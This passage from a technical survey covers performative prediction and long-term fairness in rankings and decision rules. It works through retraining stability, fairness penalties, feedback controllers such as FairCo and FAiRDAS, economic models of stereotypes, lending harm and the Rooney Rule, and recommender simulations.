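- The smoothness β limits how fast the slope changes. It changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or in the data.

If ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single performatively stable model from any starting point.

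The proof compares two models over one round of retraining. If the models start a distance d apart, their data differ by at most εd. At any given parameters, the slopes of the average loss on the two sets of data then differ by at most βεd. The first loss has zero slope at its lowest point, so the slope of the second loss there is at most βεd. Because that slope grows by at least γ per unit of distance from the second loss's lowest point, the two lowest points are at most βεd/γ apart. Each round therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, repeated retraining brings all models to the same point.

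The theorem considers only the size of the users' response, not its direction, and covers only complete retraining. The linear model shows why both limits matter. Suppose s = 1 and the operator replaces the whole correction each round with the value that would have closed the last gap, so that c_(t+1) = b_0 + r·c_t. With squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal and ε is |r|, so the theorem's condition is |r| < 1, which treats responses of 0.4 and −0.4 alike. With r = −1.2, complete retraining swings ever more widely, but retraining in steps of 0.5 converges to the fixed point. With r = 1.2, both methods fail.

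Applying the theorem to a real platform would require a value for ε. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no data set that records how a real population responds to a range of models. Collecting one would mean deploying each model and waiting for people to respond, which could be expensive or unethical. Most experiments instead take a fixed data set and add an assumed response.

The basic theory also assumes that the population finishes responding before the platform retrains. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that drivers may adapt to a navigation system within hours, while loan applicants may take years to adapt to a lending rule. Some extensions of the theory let the data depend on earlier data as well as the latest model. Others model several platforms that share a population, and some of these multi-platform systems become chaotic.

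### Stable, optimal and fair

A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data it produces. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when the platform judges each model on the data that model would produce. The two can differ because retraining fits the current data without accounting for the platform's influence on them.

For example, suppose a platform puts effort θ into introducing recruiters to B candidates. The effort costs θ²/2 and each unit earns z, which rises as recruiters get to know these candidates: z = 0.2 + 0.25θ. A platform that takes z as given does best by setting θ equal to z. If it repeats this each time z changes, it settles at θ = 0.27, with a net gain of 0.036. A platform that anticipated the recruiters' response would choose θ = 0.40 and gain 0.040. But if it then retrained taking z as given, it would observe z = 0.30 and cut θ to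 0.30, so the better choice is not stable.

If the theorem's assumptions hold and the loss does not change too fast with the data, the stable and optimal models are close together when ε is small. Stability is also easier to check, because the platform needs only the data from the model it has deployed, whereas confirming that a model is optimal requires knowing the data that every other model would have produced.

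Neither definition mentions groups. Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss fairness only briefly, but the work they cite gives little reason to expect that meeting either definition would also produce fairness. Mishler and Dalmasso found that a model trained to be fair can become unfair once its deployment changes the data. Liu and colleagues showed that measures intended to help a disadvantaged group can harm it over time, for example by changing its members' credit scores.

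*Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem directly, measuring unfairness by the gaps between groups in prediction error and participation. An earlier version (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which everyone in group A has the value 1, everyone in group B has the value 0, and the model predicts one number for all of them. A starts with 70% of the users, so the prediction with the lowest average squared error is 0.7, which gives an error of 0.09 for A and 0.49 for B. Users leave when their predictions are poor, and B's share drops from 30% to 26%. The next prediction is closer to 1, which increases B's error further. This continues until everyone in B has left, and the final model is stable and perfectly accurate for the remaining users.

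In the other example, nobody leaves, but applicants can improve their apparent qualifications, and one group can do this twenty times as much as the other. The model raises its threshold until it cancels the exaggeration by the group that can exaggerate more, and settles there. It then judges everyone in that group correctly but only 88% of the other group, because it rejects qualified applicants who could not exaggerate enough.

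### Why sorting breaks the smoothness assumption

The retraining theorem assumes that a small change in the model has a small effect on the data. Sorting violates this assumption. *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank* (Morik, Singh and colleagues, 2020) describes a news page with ten right-leaning and ten left-leaning articles. If 51% of readers want only the right-leaning articles and 49% want only the left-leaning ones, sorting by average relevance puts all ten right-leaning articles first. Under logarithmic position weights, they get 82% more exposure than the left-leaning ones. If 2% of readers switched from right to left, all ten left-leaning articles would move to the top.

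When scores are nearly tied, an arbitrarily small change in them can therefore shift a large amount of exposure. If clicks depend on exposure, the data also jump, and no finite ε can bound a jump caused by an arbitrarily small change. The theorem then offers no guarantee, even if each reader reacts only mildly.

Let x be candidate A's score minus candidate B's, and suppose that whoever ranks first does worse in the next round's data, so that the other candidate ends up 0.1 ahead. If the ranking sorts by score, the candidates swap places every round, and x alternates between 0.1 and −0.1 without settling.

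Now suppose the site puts A first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x/τ)), where a larger τ makes the order more random. The new score difference is 0.1 times the difference between B's and A's chances of being first. Near a tie, each round multiplies x by about −0.05/τ. With τ = 0.1, this factor is −0.5, so the scores settle at a tie. With τ = 0.02, it is −2.5, and the scores swing back and forth almost as widely as they did with sorting. Randomising restores smoothness, but the site still needs enough randomness to make ε small. With τ = 0.1, however, a candidate who really is better by 0.1 comes second 27% of the time.

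The probabilities also have to change smoothly as scores change. Singh and Joachims's linear program randomises the order, but its best solution lies at a corner of the set of permitted probability tables. A small change in scores can make a different corner the best one, which abruptly changes the mixture of lists.

*Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) suggests a different rule, based on how sure the platform is about each candidate. If a candidate has at least a probability ρ of being among the k best, the ranking must place them in the top k with probability at least φρ. At φ = 1 the two probabilities must be equal, because both sum to k across all candidates. A candidate with a 51% chance of being the better of two therefore comes first 51% of the time. If new data lower that chance to 49%, their exposure barely changes. The rule is intended to make rankings fair, but unlike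 sorting, it also makes exposure change smoothly with the model, as long as the estimated probabilities do.

### Fairness terms that can prevent convergence

An operator might try to get both stability and fairness by adding a fairness term to the loss each time the model retrains. Jin and colleagues show that two common ways of doing this can remove the guarantee of convergence.

One fairness correction penalises the variance of the groups' losses. In an example from Jin and colleagues, everyone in one group has input 1 and correct answer −1, and everyone in the other has input 2 and correct answer 1. The model predicts θ times the input. The groups' losses are equal at θ = 0, where both are 1, and at θ = 2, where both are 9. The penalty is zero at these two points and positive between them, so it adds a hump to a loss that was convex. With a penalty weight of 0.6, the total loss curves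 downward at θ = 1, so it is no longer strongly convex and the theorem doesn't apply. This calculation doesn't show that the cycle fails to settle, but Jin and colleagues also report experiments in which retraining with this penalty did not converge.

The other method is distributionally robust optimisation, which trains the model for the worst case among all group mixtures close to the observed one. In the paper's example, one group has the value 1, another has the value −1, and the model estimates the average. Users join the group that the estimate favours. The first group starts at 40% of users, the algorithm raises its weight to 60%, and the estimate becomes 0.2. That group then grows to 60% of users. The algorithm then raises the other group's weight to 60%, and the estimate becomes −0.2. The estimate alternates between the two values forever.

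This example is weaker evidence against the method than it appears. The calculation finds the worst mixture for the previous model and then fits a new model to that mixture, whereas the method as Jin and colleagues define it chooses the model whose worst-case loss is lowest. Here that model is θ = 0, because its loss is 1 for every mixture and any other estimate has a higher loss for at least one permitted mixture. At θ = 0 the groups become equal in size and the cycle stops. The example also violates the theorem's limit on sensitivity. The oscillation comes from the two-step shortcut, which reacts strongly to the last round's losses, much like an operator whose step size is too large.

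Jin and colleagues propose three replacements:

- Add the square of each group's loss, weighted by the group's share of users. This penalises large losses instead of differences, so making the better-served group worse off never reduces the penalty.
- Add the average square of each individual's loss. This needs no group labels, which matters for a platform that knows the race of only a small fraction of its members.
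- Multiply each group's weight by 1 + ρL, where ρ is the strength of the fairness term and L is the group's loss in the previous round, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

They prove that retraining with any of these converges to a unique stable solution if the population's sensitivity ε satisfies ε(1 + β̃/γ) < 1, where β̃ grows with the fairness weight ρ. If the loss is half the squared error and errors are no larger than 1, the formula for the two penalties requires ε to be below 1/5 at ρ = 1 and below 1/17 at ρ = 5. With a stronger fairness term, convergence is therefore guaranteed only if users react less, although retraining may still converge when the condition fails.

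The fairness guarantee is narrower. For the penalty on group losses, Jin and colleagues prove that increasing ρ never widens the gap between two groups' losses at the stable point, but they do not prove that the gap closes. They assume that the larger group always has the lower loss and that a wider gap in loss leads to a wider gap in participation.

For small ρ, the improvement is proportional to the product of the two groups' shares. That product is 0.25 for equal groups and 0.0475 when one group has 5% of the users, so, all else being equal, the penalty helps about a fifth as much when the minority is that small. In an experiment that combined real credit data with simulated responses, the penalty on individual losses reduced the gap from about 0.04 to 0.03, while the other two methods barely changed it.

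These results concern prediction errors and participation. None of them covers exposure in a sorted list.

### Controlling exposure over many lists

Control theory takes a different approach, in which a controller keeps measuring a system and adjusting it. A thermostat, for example, can regulate a room's temperature without predicting the weather. De Pasquale and colleagues apply this idea to recommender systems, which they model as three linked systems (users, recommender and creators), each with a state that depends on the others' outputs. They argue that a one-off fairness fix may fail because the feedback that produced the disparity continues. They prefer to include fairness in the objective and pursue it over time rather than enforce it at every step, and they argue that this can also benefit the platform in the long run, for instance by keeping creators from leaving.

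Morik and colleagues built a controller of this kind, called FairCo, for rankings that keep learning from clicks. A group's merit is the average relevance of its items, and the target is exposure proportional to merit. FairCo keeps a running total of how far each group has fallen behind the group with the most exposure per unit of merit. It then sorts items by

estimated relevance + λ × accumulated shortfall.

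"Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank" describes FairCo as a proportional controller, which reacts in proportion to an error. That error is a running total of the gaps from each round, so each round adds λ times its gap to the boost. This is the same update as c_(t+1) = c_t + k·m_t, with λ as the step size k.

Morik and colleagues prove that the average gap in exposure shrinks to zero at a rate of 1/τ after τ rounds, for any positive λ and however unfair the past was. With two groups, the boost exceeds any difference in estimated relevance once the accumulated shortfall passes 1/λ, because estimated relevance lies between 0 and 1. Every item in the neglected group then ranks above every item in the other, and the shortfall stops growing. Since the shortfall is bounded, its average over all rounds shrinks to zero as the number of rounds increases. With λ = 0.01, the value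 they use throughout, and no past unfairness, the shortfall can't grow much beyond 100, so the average gap is at most about 0.1 after 1,000 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000.

Sorting does not undermine the guarantee, because the guarantee is about average fairness. That average settles even if the ranking keeps flipping forever, as it does when a site alternates between ABBA and BAAB. A large λ makes the flips more severe and a small one slows progress, but neither changes the limit.

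The proof requires exposure to fall steeply enough down the ranking that a group placed last gets less exposure than its merit warrants. Under logarithmic weights, for example, the B candidates in the ranking AABB still get 57% of the A candidates' exposure. If their merit is less than 57% of the A candidates' merit, they get more than their proportional share even in last place, and no order can make exposure proportional to merit.

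The guarantee also depends on assumptions about users. In FairCo's setting, visitors arrive independently from a population that never changes, and the theorem treats each group's merit as fixed. The chance of seeing each position can vary over time, so if recruiters began scrolling further down the page, the exposure guarantee would still hold, provided the operator measured the new probabilities correctly and exposure stayed scarce.

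A change in merit is more serious. If recruiters respond to the correction by passing over B candidates, the estimated merit of those candidates drops, and so does the exposure that counts as fair under FairCo. The controller could then measure no gap while group B steadily lost exposure. The theorem also applies only to exposure. Morik and colleagues prove no convergence result for the version of FairCo that tries to equalise clicks relative to merit.

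They did test that version in simulation on a page of 30 news articles with 3,000 readers. In one experiment, up to 400 right-leaning readers arrived first, followed by an equal number of left-leaning ones. A ranker that only counted clicks favoured the articles with the early lead, while FairCo kept unfairness low however long the initial run was. The controller can therefore overcome a misleading start, but the readers' tastes were fixed, so the experiment did not test what happens when readers react to the correction.

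### Prescribing a path for the fairness parameter

In *FAiRDAS* (Misino, Calegari and colleagues, 2023), the operator chooses a threshold μ for each measure, such as a fairness gap or a loss of ranking accuracy, and sets the path along which it should fall to that threshold. In every round, an optimiser looks for the reordering whose measures come closest to these paths.

The published equation for the path contains what appears to be an error. It reads

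x_(t+1) = x_t + A·min(0, x_t − μ),

where x is the measure and A is a positive number that sets the speed. If x is above the threshold, x − μ is positive, the minimum is 0, and the measure never changes. If x is already below the threshold, the rule pushes it down further. The stability analysis in the appendix instead multiplies x by 1 − A each round, which fits a rule with the bracket reversed:

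x_(t+1) = x_t + A·min(0, μ − x_t).

This version matches the description in the text. With μ = 0.2 and A = 0.5, a gap of 0.6 falls to 0.4, then 0.3, then 0.25. Without the minimum, the path would converge for any A between 0 and 2, overshooting when A is above 1. The minimum prevents repeated swings because the rule does not change a measure once it is below the threshold.

Misino, Calegari and colleagues (2024) revised the framework in *Ensuring Fairness Stability for Disentangling Social Inequality in Access to Education*. The measure now follows x_(t+1) = x_t + λ(x_t − μ), with λ between 0 and 2, and the optimiser handles the threshold separately. As printed, this rule multiplies the distance from μ by 1 + λ at each step, so the measure moves away from the threshold μ. The text describes convergence to μ, which requires a minus sign before λ. *Long-Term Fairness Strategies in Ranking with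 Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (Giuliani, Misino and colleagues, 2024) repeats the equation with the same sign.

The 2024 experiments measured how abruptly the correction changes, which matters if people find sudden reversals unfair or alarming. The researchers ranked 100 batches of 32 students by predicted mathematics score and lowered the scores of some socio-economic groups to reduce disparity. A method that optimised each batch separately changed its penalties by an average of 0.330 from one batch to the next. FAiRDAS changed them by an average of 0.044, with a similar loss of accuracy and a smaller average disparity (0.234 against 0.423). Lower values of λ made the penalties even steadier.

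A path can converge mathematically without the real measure following it. In the 2023 experiments, FAiRDAS ranked 40 simulated AI experts from five countries, and its only action was to move chosen experts to the bottom of the list. In one data set, most of the experts came from a single country. The disparity for that data set averaged 0.516 without correction and dropped only to 0.431 with a disparity threshold of zero and no effective limit on lost accuracy. The available reorderings could not bring the measure near its target, a limit that the mathematics of the path did not reveal.

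FAiRDAS also has no term for the user response. Misino and colleagues distinguish changes in the measures caused by the operator's actions from those caused by drift in the queries (changes in who searches and what they want). They treat this drift as beyond the operator's control and estimate current conditions from recent queries. If the correction changes what recruiters search for, the operator is causing some of the drift, and the optimiser will keep choosing actions without accounting for this effect.

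## Models in which beliefs, effort and participation change

In the linear model, a fair outcome disappeared one round after the correction stopped, because users responded only to the latest ranking. Real recruiters hold beliefs that outlast a ranking, and candidates decide whether to train for a job partly by their chances of getting it. Economists and computer scientists have modelled both effects, mostly for decisions to hire, promote or lend, and have reached different conclusions about whether a temporary intervention is enough. The answer depends largely on whether the belief that holds a group back is false or has become true because people acted on it.

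### Beliefs that make themselves true

In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) model employers who promote workers to a demanding job. Two groups, A and B, have the same abilities and the same range of training costs. An employer sees a worker's group and an imperfect test result, but not whether the worker has trained. It promotes everyone whose result meets a standard, and sets a higher standard for a group it thinks less likely to have trained. Workers train if doing so improves their chance of promotion enough to be worth the cost.

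The employer's next belief about a group is the share of its members who trained under the last standard. A belief is an equilibrium if it leads to a standard under which that same share trains. Work on repeated retraining calls such a belief performatively stable. There can be several equilibria, so two otherwise identical groups can end up with different reputations, both accurate. No single employer can move a group out of its equilibrium, because workers decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet.

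In the simplest version, workers take a test that only trained workers pass and only untrained workers fail. Suppose half of trained workers and a quarter of untrained workers get an unclear result instead, and employers promote anyone they are at least 75% sure has trained. Promotion is worth 1 and training costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the share of a group that trains equals how much training raises the chance of promotion.

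If employers believe that 75% of A workers have trained, an A worker with an unclear result is 86% likely to be trained and gets the promotion. Trained A workers are then always promoted and untrained ones a quarter of the time. Training therefore raises the chance of promotion by 0.75, so 75% train, as employers believed. If employers believe that 50% of B workers have trained, a B worker with an unclear result is only 67% likely to be trained, and employers promote only B workers who pass. Trained B workers then have a 0.5 chance of promotion and untrained ones have none, so 50% train, which again matches the belief.

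Now the government requires equal promotion rates, because it can observe promotions but not test results. Employers promote 81% of A workers. If group B is small, they leave the standard for A alone and promote 81% of B workers too. Only half of B workers are trained, so employers have to promote 62.5% of the untrained ones as well. Training now raises a B worker's chance of promotion by only 37.5 percentage points, so fewer train in the next round.

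A weaker test gives the opposite result. In the right-hand column below, 70% of trained and 55% of untrained workers get an unclear result, employers need to be only 40% sure, and 45% of A workers train.

| Share of B workers who train | Stronger test (75% of A train) | Weaker test (45% of A train) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | 50% | 30% |
| After one round | 38% | 35% |
| After two rounds | 30% | 38% |
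| After three rounds | 27% | 40% |
| Eventually | 25% | 45% |

With the stronger test, the cycle settles at what Coate and Loury call a patronising equilibrium. An audit of promotion rates would find no gap in any round, even as the share of B workers who train fell by half. If the government dropped the rule, employers would go back to promoting only B workers who pass, and half of group B would once again train. With the weaker test, both groups end up facing the same standard, and the fair outcome would last even if the government dropped the rule.

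Coate and Loury prove that equal promotion rates must end the stereotype if a higher standard always means fewer promotions, because two groups with the same promotion rate then face the same standard. But a higher standard may also lead more workers to train, in which case two different standards can produce the same promotion rate. Their rough rule is that the policy works if the test provides little information, or if training is a poor investment for the average worker even under the best incentives. In the example, the average cost of training is 0.5, and the largest benefit any standard can give is 0.75 with the stronger test and 0.45 with the weaker one, so only the weaker test meets the second condition.

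In *Experimenting with Affirmative Action*, Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008) describe the two outcomes as equally plausible in theory, so evidence from real quotas matters more than further modelling. Coate and Loury suggest that rewarding workers directly for advancing would be more reliable than pressing employers to promote them, because such rewards don't lower the standard for promotion.

### Selection that lowers a group's scores

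A generous rule can also do harm when nobody changes their effort. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) model a bank that lends to people whose credit scores exceed a threshold. Borrowers gain points if they repay and lose points if they default, while the scores of people without loans stay the same on average. The update is the average change in a group's score, calculated by adding up its borrowers' expected gains and losses and dividing by the size of the whole group.

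That change, plotted against the share of the group that gets loans, forms a curve with a single peak. The curve rises while the bank is lending to people who will probably repay, and falls once the next borrower is likely to lose points.

For example, suppose repayment chances in group B are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Repaying adds 50 points to a borrower's score and defaulting subtracts 100. If the bank lends to the best-scoring share q of the group, the group's average score changes by 50(q − 1.5q²) points. The bank gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 4 from a default, so without a fairness constraint it lends to anyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying.

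| Share of group B given loans | Average change in score | Region |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +4.3 | Relative harm |
| 20% | +7.0 | The bank's own choice |
| 33% | +8.3 | No harm (the peak) |
| 47% | +7.0 | Edge of the no-harm region |
| 60% | +3.0 | Relative harm |
| 67% | 0 | No change |
| 80% | −8.0 | Active harm |

In the no-harm region, the group does at least as well as it would under a bank that only maximised profit. Under relative harm it does worse than that, and under active harm its average score falls. A profit-maximising bank never causes active harm if it is more cautious than borrowers need to be. Liu and colleagues assume that it is, because a lender loses the whole loan in a default but earns only interest on a repaid one.

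A fairness rule can put a group's lending rate almost anywhere on this curve. If the bank would lend to 80% of group A and group B is small, a rule requiring equal lending rates pulls B's rate close to 80%, and B's average score drops. If B is larger, the bank chooses a lower rate for both groups, which may be near the peak of B's curve. The other common rule requires lending to the same share of those who would repay in each group. This rule avoids active harm in some cases where equal lending rates cause it, but in other cases the reverse is true. If creditworthiness varies widely within a disadvantaged group, the rule can even make the bank lend less to that group than it otherwise would.

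Liu and colleagues also find that corrections are more likely to help if the bank has been underestimating the group, because it was lending the group too little before the correction. An operator would need to know whether the original scores were biased to predict the effect of a correction. The analysis covers one round, but a bank that caused active harm and then reapplied the rule would start the next round with a lower average score in group B.

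### Beliefs that lack evidence

If a belief about a group is simply wrong, selecting more people from that group should correct it. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (Celis, Hays and colleagues, 2020) studies a hiring panel that must include at least one candidate from an under-represented group on each shortlist. The American National Football League introduced this rule in 2003 for head coach interviews.

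The panel multiplies the worth of each B candidate by a bias factor between 0 and 1, where 1 means no bias, and shortlists those who then look best. In each round it draws the factor at random from a distribution with mean a/(a + b). After seeing how good the shortlisted candidates really are, it updates a:

new a = old a × (true worth of the shortlist) / (worth the panel had estimated).

Suppose a = b = 2, the panel draws a factor of 0.5, and the shortlist has three equally good candidates, one of them from group B. The panel estimates a total of 2.5 and then finds that the actual total is 3, so a rises to 2.4 and the average factor rises from 0.50 to 0.55. If the shortlist has no B candidate, the estimated and actual totals are equal and the panel learns nothing.

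The size of the applicant pool therefore matters. If worth is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a panel with a factor of 0.5 never rates a B candidate above 0.5. A B candidate can then reach a shortlist of three only if fewer than three A candidates are worth more than 0.5, which practically never happens with 50 A candidates. So without the rule, the panel learns mostly in the rare rounds when it draws a factor close to 1. Celis and colleagues prove that the bias then falls at a rate of roughly 1/n for n candidates, ignoring a logarithmic factor. With the rule, the rate depends on the length of the shortlist and the share of B candidates in the pool, but not on n. The panel eventually becomes unbiased in both cases, and the rule affects only how quickly this happens.

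This conclusion follows largely from the assumption that the bias factor never exceeds 1. B candidates can therefore never turn out worse than the panel expected, so evidence can only reduce the bias. In Coate and Loury's model, by contrast, employers can receive bad news about a group, and do so under a quota. Celis and colleagues also exclude panels that are openly prejudiced or that interview the required candidate only for show.

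They tested the idea with 76 online participants, who picked ten tiles out of 100 in each of 25 rounds. Half the tiles were blue and displayed about two-thirds of their true value, and participants saw the true values of their picks afterwards. In the last 15 rounds, participants who had to pick at least one blue tile picked 4.0 on average, against 2.5 for the others. Someone choosing without bias would pick about five. Excluding the compulsory tile, the first group's average was 3.0. The published means and standard deviations imply a t-statistic of about 3 for the remaining difference, not the reported 8.2, although an analysis that allowed for repeated choices by the same person gave similar results. Participants achieved 87% of the highest possible total value with the rule and 89% without it. The researchers never lifted the rule, so the experiment doesn't show whether participants would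 have kept picking more blue tiles without it.

Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming any prejudice. Firms arrive one after another and each hires one worker. They use shared data on past hires to estimate, separately for each group, how a worker's characteristics predict skill, although the two groups are in fact identical. Each firm hires the candidate with the highest predicted skill, and the next firm reruns the regression with that hire included.

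If the first few B workers happen to perform badly, firms underestimate the whole group. They then stop hiring B workers, so they get no new data to correct the estimate. Komiyama and Noda call this perpetual underestimation. With one candidate from each group per round, it tends to end, because eventually the A candidate is weak enough that a firm hires the B candidate. With many A candidates, at least one is nearly always good, so firms can keep passing over B candidates. The proof requires only slightly more than log₂ N A candidates for each B candidate, where N is the number of firms, or about ten for 1,000 firms.

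In Komiyama and Noda's model, the bad outcome can last forever because firms keep using the same estimate until someone hires a B worker. The panel in Celis and colleagues' model always recovers, since it draws a new bias in each round and is occasionally fair by chance.

Their first remedy is a subsidy for hiring workers whose skill is uncertain. It equals the difference between the most optimistic plausible estimate of a worker's skill and the best estimate, so it shrinks as data accumulate. An improved version ends the subsidy once that difference is small compared with the normal variation between workers. From then on, firms hire enough B workers on their own to keep learning. The total cost of this version hardly grows with the number of firms.

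The other remedy is the Rooney Rule, which here requires two finalists, one from each group. Interviews reveal extra information, so an underestimated B finalist sometimes wins the job and adds to the data. But if group A supplies most of the candidates, the rule lowers the quality of the finalists for as long as it is used, because the second-best A candidate is often better than the best B candidate. In a simulation with ten A and two B candidates per round, using the rule for the first 100 of 1,000 rounds and then dropping it gave better hires and fairer hiring than keeping it.

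Temporary measures are enough in Komiyama and Noda's model because workers' skills don't depend on the policy. Firms lack data, and the data they gather under the policy stay useful after it ends. In Coate and Loury's model, firms with more data would only confirm that fewer B workers have trained. Komiyama and Noda note that if workers could choose whether to train, being underestimated would discourage them and make the problem worse.

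In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018) created discrimination between groups of participants in a laboratory labour market, then paid firms to hire from the disadvantaged group, varying the size and duration of the subsidy. Komiyama and Noda cite the experiment as evidence that the policy's effects are short-lived if it ends before people change their beliefs.

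### One threshold for everyone

Raab and Liu (2021), in *Unintended Selection*, explain why a gap between two groups can persist even when an operator treats them identically and waits. In their model, a bank approves everyone above a single credit-score threshold, which it resets each round to maximise its own benefit. People become qualified or unqualified by copying whatever is common and successful in their own community.

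Let s be the share of a community that is qualified, and let W₁ and W₀ be the average success of qualified and unqualified people. The replicator equation, which biologists use for competing traits, gives the next share:

new s = s·W₁ / (s·W₁ + (1 − s)·W₀).

Each round multiplies a community's odds of being qualified, s/(1 − s), by W₁/W₀, which follows from dividing the new qualified share by the new unqualified share. With one threshold for everyone, W₁/W₀ is the same in both communities, so the ratio between their odds never changes. If one starts at 30% qualified and the other at 70%, their odds differ by a factor of 5.4 in every round.

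The process stops when qualified and unqualified people do equally well. Whether they do depends on the threshold, which depends only on the average qualification rate of the whole population. If the process stops at an average of 50%, two equally large communities can settle at 50% each, at 30% and 70%, or at any other pair with that average. A temporary subsidy for everyone doesn't help, because the system goes back to where it was once the subsidy ends.

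This gap persists even though the approvals meet a common standard of fairness, under which qualified people have the same chance of approval in both communities, and so do unqualified people. In Raab and Liu's simulation, requiring equal approval rates instead led to a patronising equilibrium, as it can in Coate and Loury's model.

Raab and Liu's alternative measures the gap in qualification each round and sets slightly different thresholds for the communities in proportion to it. Near the stable equilibrium, a higher threshold makes being qualified more worthwhile. The formula therefore sets a higher threshold for the community with fewer qualified people and a lower one for the other, which is the opposite of a normal fairness correction. In the simulation, this permanently closed the gap. Until then, equally qualified people were treated differently, to the disadvantage of the group that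 was already behind. Raab and Liu point out that the bank could also lower every threshold, so that nobody loses an approval they would otherwise have had.

The result depends on the assumption that communities never learn from each other. Raab and Liu call this their most tenuous assumption and expect that even fairly weak contact between communities would close the gap under a single threshold.

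### Equal behaviour through unequal stakes

Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, change the reward for a favourable decision instead of the threshold. They begin with two fairness criteria. Error-rate balance means people who behave alike have the same chance of a favourable decision in either group. Predictive parity means a favourable decision is equally likely to be correct in either group. Under earlier impossibility theorems, which take behaviour as fixed, an imperfect classifier generally can't satisfy both criteria if the groups behave differently.

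In Penn and Patty's model, each person decides whether to comply with a requirement, at a private cost. A person complies if the cost is at most

stakes × (chance of a favourable decision after complying − chance without complying),

where the stakes are the value of a favourable decision. The institution first randomises some decisions so that both groups have the same error rates. It then adjusts each group's stakes until equal shares comply. Penn and Patty prove that this can always satisfy both criteria without discouraging compliance in either group.

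For example, suppose that in both groups the chance of a favourable decision is 0.8 for people who comply and 0.3 for people who don't. Compliance costs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, averaging 0 in group A and 1 in group B. With stakes of 1 for everyone, 69% of A and 31% of B comply, and a favourable decision is correct 86% of the time for A but only 54% for B. Raising the stakes for B to 3, so that the same decision is worth three times as much to its members as to A's, brings B's compliance to 69% and removes the difference.

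Such inequality in compliance is unavoidable if one group has higher costs throughout, as here. If the two cumulative cost distributions cross, the institution can equalise compliance by setting stakes that put the cut-off at the crossing point. In one of Penn and Patty's cases, the crossing is at a positive cost, and equal stakes bring both groups to 84% compliance. In another, the crossing is at a negative cost, and equal stakes equalise compliance only if the institution penalises it, which reduces both groups to 16%.

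The model describes an equilibrium and has no audit rounds. Costs never change, so in the example with costs averaging 0 and 1, the original difference in compliance would return if an institution equalised the stakes again. Penn and Patty deliberately keep costs fixed to represent disadvantages that don't correct themselves.

### From shortlists to rankings

A ranking cut off after the first K places is a shortlist, so some of these results apply to it fairly directly. The Rooney Rule sets a minimum count, as FA\*IR does, but at only one depth. A group that never reaches the first K places generates no data, so a ranking model that learns from clicks is as much at risk of perpetually underestimating that group as Komiyama and Noda's firms are. Showing more B candidates for a short trial period could be enough to end the underestimation.

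The lending and promotion models carry over less well to rankings because they have no fixed number of places. Every worker who meets the standard gets promoted, so one person's training does not reduce another's chances. In a list of K places, a candidate who moves in pushes someone else out, so the score needed to get in and the benefit of training both depend on who the competitors are and whether they train. Coate and Loury's equilibria would have to be recalculated with this competition included.

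Order within the list also affects how quickly beliefs change. In Celis and colleagues' model, the panel examines everyone on its shortlist equally carefully. On a results page, a B candidate in tenth place counts toward the required minimum but gets only 29% of the first candidate's exposure under logarithmic weights. If recruiters learn in proportion to what they look at, the rule would change their beliefs much more slowly than the theorem suggests.

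Clicks are also worse evidence of skill than what firms have in Komiyama and Noda's model. Those firms observe the true skill of everyone they hire, whereas clicks depend partly on a candidate's position in the ranking. A model retrained on clicks that aren't adjusted for position might keep ranking B candidates highly after the correction ends. This would look like a lasting change in recruiters' beliefs even if those beliefs had not changed.

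These models mostly leave out the choice to participate. Everyone applies to the bank in every round of Raab and Liu's model, and everyone in Coate and Loury's model is matched with employers. Raab and Liu suggest treating participation as one more strategy that people can copy. On a real site, candidates who get no messages may leave before recruiters have changed their minds.

In one respect, a ranking correction may be safer than a promotion quota. Coate and Loury's policy fixes who gets promoted, whereas a ranking only determines who is seen, and recruiters can still apply their own test. Suppose they use the stronger test from the earlier example and accept only B candidates who pass. If they see 40% of B candidates, trained or not, training raises the chance of a job by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If a correction raises that visibility to 80%, the benefit of training rises to 0.4. But a correction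 can still weaken the incentive to train if the ranking itself had been rewarding training. Suppose recruiters also accept unclear results, and the site used to show 90% of trained B candidates and 10% of untrained ones. Showing 90% of both would reduce the benefit of training from 0.875 to 0.675.

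## Simulations of repeated reordering

A simulation can run the whole audit cycle with artificial users in place of recruiters or listeners. The researcher starts with data, usually a public record of what real people played, bought or rated. A recommender trained on these data scores every item for every user, and a reordering rule changes the resulting lists. A choice model (a formula for how users react to a list) then determines which items the artificial users pick. The simulation adds those picks to the data, retrains the recommender and begins another round.

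Only the starting data come from real people. After the first correction, the choice model generates everything users do, so the researcher chooses the user response, directly or indirectly, instead of observing it.

### Promoting women in music recommendations

In 2021, Ferraro and colleagues ran their λ method, which moves every male artist down λ places, for 20 rounds. They used records from about 112,000 users of the music site Last.fm and a common recommender called alternating least squares (ALS), which represents each user and artist as a set of numbers and recommends the artists whose numbers best fit the user's.

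Before any correction, whether the recommendations looked fair depended on how fairness was measured. Women made up 25.4% of recommended artists, almost exactly their share of past listening (25.3%). But on average, nearly seven artists came before the first woman on a list, compared with fewer than one before the first man.

In each round, every simulated user played all ten artists at the top of the list. With λ = 7, women's share of recommendations rose almost 2 percentage points above their share of past listening, and with λ = 20 it rose more than 6 points above. The researchers measured accuracy with nDCG@10, a score that is higher when artists the user really listens to appear near the top of the first ten. The score dropped by 4.9% on average for λ = 7 and by 15% for λ = 20. It was calculated on a fifth of each user's original listening, so it measured fit to old tastes. New artists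 that a user had come to like would still have counted as errors.

The gains in share look small for such large shifts. If every fourth artist on a list were a woman, moving each man down 20 places would immediately put six women in the top ten, yet the reported share only just passed 31%. The reported share therefore probably covers a longer list than the ten artists that users played. If so, most of the gain would have come from retraining, because reordering a list does not change who is on it.

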